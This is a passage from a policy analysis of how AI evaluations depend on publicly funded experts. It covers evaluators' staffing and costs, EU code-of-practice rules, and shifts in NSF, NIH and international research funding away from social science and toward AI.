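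Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in several Danish occupations, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The two studies may not contradict each other, because they measure different things. In the American study, an occupation is "exposed" if AI could help with its tasks, whereas the Danish survey recorded what employers had actually done. If firms stop hiring junior workers because they expect AI to replace them, exposed occupations will lose young workers even at firms that haven't adopted AI.

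A finding of no effect can also mean that the data were too imprecise to detect one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (Meng and Chen, 2026) reports that American workers spent only about 4% to 6% of their hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and that they reported saving around 2% of their hours. The paper recalculates two American comparisons that had found no clear job losses. Under the paper's assumptions, neither comparison could rule out that employers had turned all of the saved time into lower employment.

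Researchers also can't use records to find effects that nobody thought to record. One way to discover them is fieldwork, which involves watching and interviewing people where they live or work. The Danish survey did something similar on a small scale by asking workers to describe their new tasks in their own words. Many teachers wrote about detecting homework that students had produced with AI. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, and a study of users alone would have missed these teachers.

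### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel and colleagues compared what developers and outsiders publish about social impacts. They examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 sources that appeared later. They looked for seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
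- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

The researchers scored the detail of each report from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough information to understand the result. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged 2.64. Some of this gap arises because the researchers searched for outside studies on each subject, so those studies naturally covered it, while a developer's report could score zero on any subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

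Outside researchers do much of the detailed work on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance. They can do little to study data workers' working conditions, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms, and just 8% of developers' reports mention working conditions.

Developers' reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023, and their reporting on bias also declined. One developer told the researchers that bias was "not a priority right now", partly because of the political climate. Reporting on bias, but not on environmental impact, recovered for the 11 models released in the third quarter of 2025. The survey's searches ended that October, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

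These results support using outside evaluators more than they support using social scientists. A computer scientist can run a bias benchmark or estimate a model's energy use, though defining bias well takes some social science. The survey also left out the effects of AI systems in use, so it doesn't show who is better at studying them.

### Could developers answer these questions themselves?

Developers may now be better placed than universities to answer some questions. They can see what people do with AI across millions of conversations, while an academic survey takes months and relies on people's memories. Anthropic analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in September 2026 and found that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Velez and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that chatbots have few opportunities to persuade voters.

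Anthropic also classifies whether people use Claude to do a task for them or to help them do it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these classifications to show that young workers' employment had fallen where AI mostly did tasks for people, but not where it mostly helped people do them. Developers employ economists who can do such analyses. OpenAI's loneliness trial also followed good academic practice, with hypotheses registered in advance and approval from an ethics board.

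An AI company's usage data cover only its own users. Humlum and Vestergaard note that their survey could also cover people who don't use chatbots, users of rival products, and the training and tools that employers provide. Usage data also don't show how anyone's pay changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed a payroll company's records to connect Claude use with employment.

Anthropic's 0.51% is also easy to misread because it is a share of conversations, not people. A small share of conversations can reach a large share of users. In the persuasion experiment, basic income came up in only 3.4% of the hidden-persuasion group's conversations, but 60% of the group encountered it.

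Developers control who sees their data, so they could fill many of these gaps by linking it to surveys and public records or by letting outsiders do so. Either way, someone has to choose the comparison group, define the outcome and work out what is missing from the records. Anyone who argues for in-house economists therefore accepts that evaluation needs domain experts and disagrees only about who should employ them. Those economists also learned their methods at universities, in the fields covered by SBE, the NSF directorate that the president has proposed to close.

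## How evaluators find and pay experts

The second premise is that evaluators draw their experts from publicly funded fields. This is true in the sense that almost every virologist and economist trained at a university. But the argument also depends on where these experts work when an evaluator needs them. An evaluator that hires professors for a few days at a time would soon notice if their laboratories closed, while one that relies on consultancies or government scientists might not notice for years.

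### Government institutes

CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, has six small teams. Its chemistry and biology team builds benchmarks and tests whether AI systems can predict and design biological molecules, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. At the end of September 2026, none of the teams was hiring. Employees must be US citizens, and they work in person in Washington or San Francisco.

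When recruiting in December 2025, CAISI, as it was then called, offered ordinary federal jobs, guest researcher posts and collaborations with non-profits. Its list of wanted specialists included computational biologists but not virologists, social scientists or even chemists, although it planned to test AI systems' abilities in chemistry. Computational biologists may never have grown a virus, so this call would not necessarily have brought in the laboratory skills that evaluators find hardest to replace.

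CAISSI can also draw on outside experts. Its chemistry and biology team works with specialists in government, AI companies and other evaluation groups, and another team manages partnerships with universities. NIST lists one route directly from academic research, a fellowship programme that places scientists in federal laboratories. The programme selects fellows twice a year. Among CAISSI's teams, only the one that studies AI in real settings takes part.

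Money limits how far the centre can expand. Its appropriation has stayed at $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, for a total of about $15 million this year. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. The more familiar funding ratio of one to eight leaves out the loan, and both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

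A bill in the House of Representatives would authorise $20 million a year for the American centre, CAISI, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. CAISI has also lost staff and gone through two directors in 2026, according to ABC News, and this turnover probably makes recruitment harder.

Officials usually blame low pay for the government's difficulty in hiring. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more.

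Those figures are for AI researchers, and young biologists often earn much less. The cap was about $195,000 in 2025, while NIH's standard pay for a new postdoc was about $62,000, so a federal job could mean a large raise for a young virologist. If CAISI has trouble finding biologists, its closed vacancies and citizenship rule are more likely reasons than its pay.

Britain has a similar pay gap. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised most of its technical jobs with salaries between £65,000 and £145,000, including an allowance for technical skills. A postdoc at a British university earns roughly £40,000.

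The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under EU law, buys much of its technical help from outside. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of work on AI safety, including a contract on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The winning bidder for such a contract has to find the biologists. EU rules also provide for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the office.

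### Non-profits, companies and universities

A benchmark needs many specialists for a short time, so keeping them all on staff makes little sense. SecureBio built its virology test with questions from dozens of virologists. Humanity's Last Exam was open to anyone who could write a hard enough question. Its nearly 1,000 contributors came from more than 500 institutions and were mostly professors, other researchers and people with graduate degrees. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Everyone else whose question was accepted was named as an author of the paper but received no money.

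Publications help academics get jobs and grants, so authorship is worth much more to them than to a chemist at a drug company. An evaluator that offers authorship as part of its compensation will therefore tend to attract university researchers, and would have to offer more money if there were fewer of them.

Some universities build benchmarks with their own people. Nearly 100 teachers and students at Peking University produced a chemistry benchmark whose first release had 500 questions. *ChemBench*, another chemistry test, came from a new research group whose members collected and reviewed questions every day, according to *Behind the ChemBench Paper*. Neither project was about dangerous abilities, but both suggest that universities can supply a lot of evaluation work without a separate budget, because the people doing it already have salaries or student stipends. That support could disappear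 if the grants behind it are cut, and the loss would not appear in any evaluator's accounts.

AI developers recruit some experts directly. In 2023 OpenAI invited specialists in fields including chemistry, biology, psychology and political science to join a paid network of red-teamers. It said some members might work as few as five to ten hours a year, which a professor could do alongside a full-time job.

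Developers can also hire a contractor that already employs the experts. Signature Science, for example, offers AI developers its own chemists, biologists and specialists in weapons threats, and advertises their practical laboratory experience. A cut to university grants wouldn't directly affect these employees, but the company would still need universities to train their successors.

In societal-impact evaluation, by contrast, university researchers often run the whole study. If a political scientist loses the grant for a persuasion experiment, there may be no evaluator to look for a replacement, and the study doesn't happen. The second premise is therefore more directly true of societal-impact evaluation, even though the government institutes advertise less for social scientists.

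### The people behind DualChem

Experts did at least five jobs for DualChem, the chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published with CAISSI in October 2026. Government specialists helped decide which topics to cover and how to classify the questions. Other experts wrote or reviewed the questions, and most of the writers had advanced degrees (Sehwag 2026, *Introducing DualChem*).

Experts also marked examples as benign or harmful so that Scale could compare the models' judgements with theirs. The two agreed only weakly. The models often answered a question even when they had identified that it could serve a harmful purpose.

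The fifth job was to take part in an experiment, in which people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without help from an AI system and about 48% with it. DualChem therefore provides some evidence of uplift as well as model scores, although its participants were chemistry graduates, not novices. The models on their own averaged about 50%, and the best reached about 67%, so the graduates apparently got less help from the AI than the best models could have given them.

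A Scale executive told FedScoop that in the partnership, Scale had the staff and experience to build tests, while the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring people together. The government therefore got a chemistry benchmark without having to employ the chemists who wrote it. The executive added that Scale could repeat the process in any field the government cared about.

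DualChem's implications for the second premise are less clear. Sehwag gives the question writers' degrees but not their employers. They could have been university chemists earning extra money, industrial chemists, or people who work for Scale full time. Their degrees show that someone had trained them, probably a university, but not whether this year's research grants were paying their salaries.

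Scale and the government signed their research agreement in February 2025 and published the benchmark 20 months later. Some of that time may have gone into deciding what to test or into other work under the agreement. But a government that wants a benchmark for a newly discovered danger probably can't count on getting it in a few weeks, even with a willing contractor.

### What evaluations cost

The Active Site trial, which found no significant benefit from AI for beginners in a laboratory, cost $1.9 million. One of its organisers, writing for METR, compares this with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, FutureHouse's set of questions about practical biology research, and an estimated $0.4 million for SecureBio's virology test. LAB-Bench is unrelated to the similarly named LabBench tasks built from laboratory records.

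SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* gives the cost of a benchmark as tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and the cost of a large enough uplift study as millions. LAB-Bench's cost is far above the range for benchmarks, but it is also unusually big, with more than 2,400 questions compared with 322 in the virology test. Both work out at around $1,200 a question. This may be a coincidence, since there are only two benchmarks and one of the costs is an estimate, but it is what one would expect if most of the money goes on writing and checking questions.

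Reusing a benchmark saves money, but not for long if models soon outscore the experts. According to the METR article, this usually happens within months, which brings a benchmark's yearly cost closer to that of a trial. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so the organisers can add another AI model cheaply once they have recruited the participants.

The organiser concludes that a lack of talent, especially in operations, is a bigger obstacle to such trials than a lack of money. Four people had to focus on the trial for more than a year to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval, recruit participants and run the study. Someone experienced in managing medical trials might do much of this as well as a virologist. If such managers are the scarcest people in AI evaluation, the worry about shrinking scientific fields looks somewhat misplaced.

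The organiser, who had just run a trial with beginners, was also encouraging readers to apply for jobs at Active Site. One unsolved problem in the same article is how to search hundreds of pages of conversations for bad advice from an AI system, which takes people who know biology. Studies with expert participants would need many more such people. A shortage of good managers may be the main constraint on evaluators' current trials, but a shortage of specialists could become the constraint on the next ones.

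Whether money is an obstacle also depends on who is paying. A large AI company can easily afford $1.9 million, but that would be almost a fifth of CAISSI's annual appropriation. The organiser recommends running such trials about twice a year.

### How small is the demand?

If each evaluation needs only a few dozen specialists, even a field that has shrunk badly might supply them. Virology is a good test of this because it is fairly small and evaluators clearly want its knowledge.

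The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts about 20,000 jobs for microbiologists. This includes virologists but leaves out many professors, whom the bureau counts as teachers. If there are a tenth as many virologists as jobs in that count, there are 2,000, though the one-tenth ratio is a guess and probably low.

Suppose that in a busy year evaluators build ten virology tests, each of which takes 60 virologists 20 hours. The total is 12,000 hours, or about seven people working full time for a year. That is roughly 0.3% of the working time of 2,000 virologists. If the field lost half its members, the share would still be under 1%.

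Evaluators need an even smaller share of chemists. The American Chemical Society has more than 150,000 members, so evaluators could build a benchmark like DualChem many times over and still employ only a small fraction of the profession.

An eight-week trial with 150 virologists as participants would take more work, around 25 person-years. That is still only a little over 1% of the field's time for a year, but one virologist in 13 would have to agree to take part.

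These figures are a serious problem for the argument as a whole, because they suggest that a general decline in virology would have to be enormous before evaluators ran out of virologists. They don't refute the second premise, since evaluators may depend on experts from universities even if they use very few of them.

### When a small demand still goes unmet

However, an evaluator usually needs a virologist who meets specific requirements. The virologist may need to know a particular family of viruses, be legally able to do the work, have no stake in the result and be free next month. The table shows how many of 2,000 virologists remain as such requirements are applied. The shares are invented to illustrate how the requirements combine.

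| Requirement | Assumed share who meet it | Virologists left |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the relevant family of viruses | 1 in 20 | 100 |
| Is a US citizen | 1 in 2 | 50 |
| Has no conflict of interest and accepts the confidentiality terms | 1 in 2 | 25 |
| Is free within a month | 1 in 5 | 5 |

An evaluator who needs six people would not find them, even in a field of 2,000. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, and some evaluators can drop a requirement. For example, CAISSI's citizenship rule applies to its employees, while a non-profit can often ask a specialist abroad.

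Citizenship requirements can exclude many people in American science, where more than half of postdocs hold temporary visas. Security clearance requirements are stricter. FAS notes that evaluators can do much of their work without classified information, but may need clearances to test whether a model could reveal particular secrets. A university virologist is unlikely to have a clearance, and getting one can take months.

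Conflicts of interest become harder to avoid as a specialty gets smaller. If only 20 people work on a family of viruses and an AI developer has already paid ten of them for advice, an outside evaluator has to either accept experts with a conflict or choose from the remaining ten. The developer may not have intended this, since anyone looking for good advice would go to the same people the evaluator would have chosen.

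Short notice may be the most common problem. According to METR, AI companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after training ends. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. A professor who is teaching or a postdoc in the middle of an experiment may not be able to stop for a week when a company finishes training a model.

In the table, losing a fifth of all virologists would reduce the final number from five to four. Giving people enough notice for three in five to be free, instead of one in five, would raise it from five to 15. If the aim is to find experts for next month's evaluation, planning ahead could therefore help more than reversing an ordinary research funding cut. Evaluators could also keep a list of specialists who have already completed the paperwork, and pay them to be available.

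Planning ahead works less well if the cuts are uneven. A narrow specialty may consist of a handful of laboratories, each with a few trained people and its own samples and methods. If two close, the specialty could lose half its experts in a year when virology as a whole loses 2%. National figures for the field would barely show the loss, so an evaluator would discover it only when looking for an expert.

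### What European rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has the clearest rules about who should carry out evaluations. Companies that make AI models can sign it to show how they comply with EU law. One chapter covers the most capable models and what the EU calls systemic risks, which include help with chemical and biological weapons.

Under this chapter, an evaluation team must combine technical knowledge of AI with expertise in the risk it is testing. The Code gives three examples of suitable experience: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience in a relevant area; having designed an evaluation method that is widely used or peer-reviewed; or three years of work in a directly relevant field. The Code does not tie evaluation to universities, so an industrial chemist could qualify as easily as a professor.

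Developers who sign must also bring in independent external evaluators who have significant expertise in the risk, have experience testing models, and can protect sensitive information. Few virologists have run an AI evaluation and few AI researchers know virology, so in practice the requirement favours organisations that employ or can borrow both. There are not many such organisations, regardless of the size of the scientific fields they draw on.

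The Code exempts a developer from using outside evaluators for a risk if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be acceptable. It also exempts a developer that searched early and found no one qualified. Its example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

The second exception means that a shortage of experts need not delay a model's release. The developer can comply with the Code by publishing a call, finding nobody suitable and relying on its own tests. The exception is hard to avoid, because a requirement that nobody could meet would amount to a ban on release. But a failed search is weak evidence that a field lacks qualified people. They may have been busy during those four weeks, found the fee too low or already been working for the developer.

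## Where research money has moved

By 5 July 2026, nine months into the US fiscal year, NSF's directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences (SBE) had made 38 awards, compared with an average of 357 by that date in 2021 to 2024. Its computing directorate, which funds research on AI along with networks, data and other parts of computer science, had made 474, compared with an average of 838. Agarwal (2026) reports these counts in an article for AAU, *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, using data from Grant Witness, a project that tracks disruptions to federal grants.

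NSF's award counts can support either view on whether money has moved from social science to AI. Social science awards fell by 89% and computing awards by 43%, so both fields lost awards. But NSF normally makes 2.3 computing awards for every social science award (838 ÷ 357), and in 2026 it had made 12.5 (474 ÷ 38).

### Shares and levels

A field's level is the amount of funding it receives, and its share is that amount as a fraction of the total. When the total shrinks, a field's share can rise while its level falls. The table gives both for NSF awards up to 5 July. Its fifth row is the total minus the four directorates above it.

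| Part of NSF | Usual awards | Awards in 2026 | Change in level | Usual share | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 357 | 38 | −89% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| Science education | 500 | 45 | −91% | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| Computing | 838 | 474 | −43% | 14.3% | 21.8% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 1,350 | 550 | −59% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| Rest of NSF, including biology and engineering | 2,820 | 1,072 | −62% | 48.1% | 49.2% |
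| All of NSF | 5,865 | 2,179 | −63% | 100% | 100% |

Computing's share grew by half even though it had 364 fewer awards than usual. Mathematics and the physical sciences also gained share while losing 800 awards. These fields gained share mainly because awards in social science and science education almost disappeared, so the larger shares don't show that NSF put more money into them.

The supply of experts depends more on the amount of funding a field receives than on its share of the total, because laboratories need enough money to pay students. Shares are better evidence of priorities. The third premise, that public money is moving from other fields to AI, needs evidence about the amounts going to both, and these counts for AI are evidence against it.

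Computing awards are a poor measure of AI funding. For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked for $655 million for AI at NSF but only $346 million for the entire computing directorate. Other parts of NSF would therefore have had to spend at least $309 million of the AI money. AI awards could have grown while computing awards fell, and counts by directorate would not show it.

### The last months of fiscal 2026

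NSF makes many of its awards in the summer, so the July figures exaggerate the loss for the full year. *Astronomy, Materials Science Awards Plummet at NSF*, by the science policy reporter Zhang (2026), reports that by 9 September the agency had made over 40% fewer research grants than in recent years. NSF reportedly planned to finish the year 46% below its 2021–24 average, mainly because the White House was holding back $1 billion. With about 11,380 awards in an average year, that would leave roughly 6,000. *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reports that NSF was still more than $1 billion behind on grants on 21 September, nine days before the year ended.

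If SBE's awards are normally spread over the year in the same way as NSF's as a whole, it would make about 690 in a typical year. To catch up with the rest of the agency and finish only 46% down, it would have had to make around 340 awards in 12 weeks over the summer, after making 38 in the previous 40 weeks. Its final loss was probably somewhat smaller than 89%, but social science almost certainly remained among the fields that lost most.

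By 5 July NSF had committed $2.2 billion, 35% less than the average of $3.4 billion by that date. The number of awards was down more, by 63%. Republicans on the House Science Committee said in June that the year's total funding was "very commensurate" with earlier years.

Part of the difference comes from what the dollar figures include. A typical grant lasts several years, and an agency can use up its budget by paying the later years of existing grants early, without starting any new projects. NSF appeared to have spent its full appropriation in fiscal 2025, but *The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations* (Ross, 2026) found that the budgets of the new projects it approved totaled only about $6 billion, over 25% less than the year before. NSF made about 8,650 awards that year, the fewest since 1985.

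Award counts can also understate a loss. Physics had only about 13% fewer awards than usual in September, but its funding had fallen further because the average award was smaller. Both measures are necessary because the number of awards shows how many projects are starting, while the dollars determine how many people each project can pay.

### What the president asked for and what NSF did

The White House's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have cut most parts of NSF heavily and by similar proportions. The Congressional Research Service compares the request with NSF's spending plan for 2024, the latest year for which it had figures by directorate.

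| NSF directorate | Proposed change in budget, 2024 plan to 2026 request | Change in awards by 5 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | −68% | −89% |
| Computing | −65% | −43% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | −67% | −59% |
| Science education | −75% | −91% |

The proposed cuts to social science and computing differed by only three percentage points, but the declines in awards differed by 46 points. The proposed cuts were therefore a poor predictor of how the two fields would fare relative to each other.

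Congress largely rejected the proposal. It gave NSF $8.75 billion, about 3% less than the year before, and told the agency in the accompanying report not to cut SBE's budget by more than 5%. Widder argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (2026), a critical history of the agency, that NSF lost standing with the White House over two decades while the appropriations committees kept defending it. That defence had made little difference to the number of social science awards by July 2026.

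The clearest evidence of a move toward AI is in the 2026 budget request for NSF. The agency had planned to spend about $636 million on AI in 2024, or 7% of its budget. The request would have raised this by 3%, to $655 million, while cutting the agency's total budget by more than half, so AI would have made up 17% of the remainder. Funding for biotechnology, another priority area, would have fallen by 30%.

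NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) keeps AI at $655 million, the same as in the previous request. Prices have risen by more than 3% since 2024, so the money would buy less AI research than NSF had planned for 2024. AI's share would still be more than twice as large as in 2024, because the agency's regular budget would shrink to $3.96 billion. The headline total of $4.86 billion overstates the funding for researchers because it includes $900 million for an Antarctic icebreaker.

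Fiscal 2027 began in October 2026 without a final decision from Congress on funding. Senate appropriators had only just released their science funding bills in mid-November, according to AIBS's *Latest Public Policy Report* (2026), a newsletter from an association of biologists. A week later AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026), a physics institute's policy bulletin, still referred to a continuing resolution, a temporary law that usually extends the previous year's funding. The Senate has so far supported NSF's budget more than the president has, but the experience of 2026 suggests that even a generous appropriation would not guarantee awards to any particular field.

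### The planned closure of SBE

On 3 April 2026, NSF's leaders announced that they would close SBE during fiscal 2027. They proposed to move its support staff, and any grants that fit the administration's priorities, to other parts of the agency.

The directorate provides nearly two thirds of federal funding for basic academic research in the social, behavioural and economic sciences, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin sued over 'crushing blow' to science* (2026). Reports often shorten this claim. Law360's *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit*, for example, describes SBE as funding 64% of American research in the social sciences. That would be a much larger amount, since American research also includes work paid for by universities, foundations, companies and other federal programmes.

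In August, an NSF spokesperson said that the SBE directorate "has not been shut down" and that the agency was planning prudently for the president's 2027 agenda (McMurray, 2026, *Future remains uncertain for U.S. federal funding of behavioral, cognitive science*). But by then, according to a former programme director, the agency had frozen hiring at SBE and was not replacing programme directors whose terms ended. These scientists organise reviews and recommend awards, so few people would be left to distribute any money that did arrive.

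Two decisions that month affected future awards more directly. On 17 August NSF opened 12 competitions for basic research, worth $1.5 billion in total, and none were in SBE. On 25 August it published the rules for its next graduate fellowships, which pay for students' training. The list of participating directorates omitted SBE, and several subjects were no longer eligible, including political science, communications, public policy and cultural anthropology. COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) describes both changes. COSSA represents social science associations and campaigns against the closure, but the competitions and eligibility rules are public.

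The new fellowship rules exclude political science and anthropology, but COSSA's list of removed subjects does not include economics or psychology. Political scientists design experiments on persuasion and anthropologists do fieldwork, and both methods are useful for studying AI's effects. NSF had just chosen a record 2,599 fellows in 2026, up from 1,500 in 2025, but the rules narrow the range of subjects that the next group can study.

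On 9 November 2026, FABBS, two other scientific societies and two researchers sued NSF in federal court in Massachusetts. They argue that NSF acted without consulting the National Science Board, whose approval Congress had required for such a decision. They also say that the agency has stopped funding opportunities for basic SBE research, sent home the scientists on loan from universities and reassigned nearly all the permanent staff. Spitalniak (2026) reports in *Researchers and faculty sue NSF over axing of its social science unit* that the plaintiffs say the closure violates the Administrative Procedure Act, the law on how federal agencies make decisions.

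The law is less clear than the complaint suggests. The 5% limit on cuts to SBE was in a report, and instructions in such reports generally don't bind an agency the way a statute does. Wendy Naus, who heads COSSA and wants to keep the directorate, told McMurray that NSF probably has some authority to make the change, though she thinks it is defying Congress's intent. If the plaintiffs win, they could also save the office without getting its awards restored. Naus thinks that would still be worthwhile, because SBE would be almost impossible to rebuild once it had closed.

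Supporters of the closure could reply that NSF can fund social science without a social science directorate. The plan lists behavioural and cognitive science among the work that could move elsewhere. If that happens, counts by directorate will exaggerate the loss, because a psychology grant from the computing directorate will count as a computing award. The former programme director thought that splitting up SBE would make a proposal less likely to reach a reviewer who knew the field. A transfer in 2027 also can't explain why SBE made so few awards in 2026.

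### Chemistry and biology

Chemistry is in NSF's directorate for mathematics and physical sciences. By 9 September, chemistry awards were down by more than 30% from the 2021–24 average. Awards fell by more than 40% in materials research and by half in astronomy. In its calls for proposals, NSF anticipates at least another year of low numbers, with over 30% fewer grants in fiscal 2027 in every field of the directorate except physics. These plans depend on what Congress appropriates.

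A chemist who lost an NSF grant could still have money from NIH, the Department of Energy or a company, and AI evaluators need only a small fraction of chemists. A 30% fall in awards at one agency is therefore a bad sign for the training of chemists but weak evidence of how many are available now.

Biology is harder to judge from NSF's figures because NSF mostly supports basic research on plants, animals, ecosystems and cells. Virologists and other scientists who study human disease depend much more on NIH. The White House asked for a 71.5% cut to NSF's biology directorate in 2026, the largest proposed for any main scientific field except engineering. None of NSF's eight directorates was on course to match its usual number of awards.

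### AI and infectious disease at NIH

NIH has kept its overall budget, but Kim (2026) warns that the steady total hides deeper disruptions to biomedical research (*Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*).

The main NIH institute for infectious disease, for example, had a budget of roughly $6.6 billion in 2025. The White House asked to cut this by more than a third for 2026, but Congress kept it near its previous level. Yet in March 2025, NIH had ended a programme of nine research centres developing drugs against viruses with pandemic potential, for which it had announced $577 million in 2022. Losing a centre could make it harder for evaluators to find a specialist in one of those virus families, even though the institute's appropriation barely changed. Inflation also reduces what a flat budget can buy, and the total doesn't show whether the institute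 is replacing virologists' grants with grants for immunology or allergies, which it also funds.

*An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) examined 58,746 projects from fiscal 2025 and classified 9,363 of them, or 15.9%, as AI projects. The classification used a language model to identify, from each project's title, abstract and keywords, whether developing or applying AI was a substantial part of the work.

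The average AI project received $675,129, 13.4% more than the $595,135 average for other projects. AI projects therefore accounted for about 17.7% of the money. Nananukul and Kejriwal call the difference a funding premium, but they compare different kinds of project, so their numbers don't show that scientists can get more money by adding AI to a proposal. AI projects that combine and summarise data, for instance, averaged $815,884, and pooling records from several hospitals is expensive whether or not anyone analyses them with AI. Measuring a premium would require comparing projects of the same type, size and length.

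The study also covers only one year, so it can't show that AI's share is growing. Finding a trend would require classifying earlier years' projects with the same model and instructions. The choice of categories can make a large difference. The model first put 41.5% of the AI projects under "other" diseases, but only 17.7% after the researchers revised the rules.

The bigger difficulty for the third premise is that much of this work is biomedical research that uses AI. Of the AI projects, 1,024 concerned infectious disease and 1,393 concerned mental health or substance use. If a virologist with a grant to find drug targets in the laboratory renews it with a plan to use machine learning for part of the search, the AI total goes up by one project, but the virologist is still working on the same virus. At the average size of an AI project, the 1,024 infectious disease projects would be worth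 about $690 million. An analyst could correctly count that money as either AI or infectious disease funding.

Evaluating AI takes people who know both a scientific field and AI, so these projects may even help. But a grant can also keep the name of a field while paying for different skills. If the virologist replaces a laboratory assistant with a programmer, the laboratory will train fewer people to grow viruses. Award titles and abstracts don't show which has happened.

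### The $5 billion for AI in science

In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for scientific research. The money would pay for research awards, datasets and facilities, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). The spending is part of the Genesis Mission, a White House programme announced in November 2025 without a defined budget.

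Kratsios said that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The pledge is therefore mostly a plan to redirect existing budgets, and it fits the third premise more closely than anything in the NSF award counts. The pledged amount is 500 times the annual appropriation of the government's AI testing centre.

It is still a pledge, and some of the agencies may already have been planning to spend part of the money on AI. It is also unclear who would receive the money. NSF's contribution includes automated experiments and very large scientific datasets that AI systems can use. A chemistry department could win an award to build such a dataset, so some of the AI money could go to chemists. A sociology department would have a harder time finding something to apply for.

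Some public AI money could also pay for evaluation. NSF's 2027 budget request includes test beds where researchers can design, evaluate and deploy AI systems in realistic settings. How much these help depends on who works there. A test bed staffed only by engineers could measure a medical chatbot's speed and accuracy without finding out how it affects patients.

### Britain, the European Union, China and New Zealand

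Other governments have also made AI a research priority, but few have cut social science funding as openly as the United States. Their official figures are hard to compare because each government divides its budget differently.

UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder in Britain, has a budget of £38.6 billion for the four years from April 2026. Its AI strategy sets aside £1.6 billion over that period, or about 4%. The budget is divided mainly by purpose, such as curiosity-driven research and support for companies, so it doesn't show whether money for the AI programmes is being moved from chemistry or sociology. A British social scientist could also receive part of the £1.6 billion for studying AI. The 4% figure is not comparable with the 17% in NSF's request, because NSF counts AI work across its directorates and UK Research and Innovation counts money it has set aside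 for AI.

In October 2025 the European Commission said it aimed to double annual AI spending in Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, to more than €3 billion. The programme spends an average of about €13 billion a year, so AI would make up more than a fifth. The €3 billion includes work that uses AI in other sciences. The European Research Council, the part of the programme that funds basic research, is somewhat protected from political shifts between fields because it divides its money among disciplines largely according to how much their scientists apply for. If social scientists' share of that money fell, the most likely reason would be that other fields had submitted more proposals.

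China's central government planned to raise its science and technology spending by 10% in 2025, to about 398 billion yuan. At that rate of growth, AI's share can rise without any other field losing money. Most social scientists apply to a separate national fund, so comparing fields within the country's natural science foundation would leave them out. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 encourages social scientists to work with AI and to study how it affects human judgement and ethics. The published totals don't show how much funding accompanies the plan, or whether researchers may report findings that embarrass the government or its leading companies.

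New Zealand made the most direct cut. Its Marsden Fund, which supports basic research chosen by scientists, awarded about NZ$75 million in 2024. That December the government abolished the fund's humanities and social science panels and told it to spend around half its money on research with economic benefits. The minister named physics, chemistry, mathematics, engineering and biomedical science as the fields that would make a difference to the economy.

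A shift in research funding can weaken one kind of AI evaluation while strengthening another. New Zealand's new policy did not single out AI as the beneficiary, but if it works as intended, the country will have fewer people to study how chatbots affect its society and perhaps more chemists and biologists who could help test chatbots for dangerous abilities.

### Has the money gone to AI?

The test for the third premise was whether awards had fallen in other fields and grown in AI. Awards in American social science have clearly fallen. NSF awards in chemistry have also fallen, but by less. The evidence for virology is mixed, because particular programmes have closed while the main institute's appropriation has held up.

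There is much less evidence for the second half. AI gained a larger share of the president's requests for NSF, but the requested amount rose by only 3% and then stopped rising. Awards in computing fell. The $5 billion pledge would actually move money if the agencies carry it out and don't count existing work toward it. AI is a substantial part of research at NIH, but one year of data can't show whether it has grown or which fields lost money to it.

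Better evidence would come from classifying every award over about ten years by the researchers' field and by whether they are developing AI, using it or studying its effects. An analyst could then distinguish a virologist who has started using AI from one who has lost a grant to a computer scientist. The records would also have to cover funders other than the federal government. In November 2026, for example, California voters approved $8.4 billion in bonds for immunology research, according to AIBS, and none of that money will appear in federal award counts.

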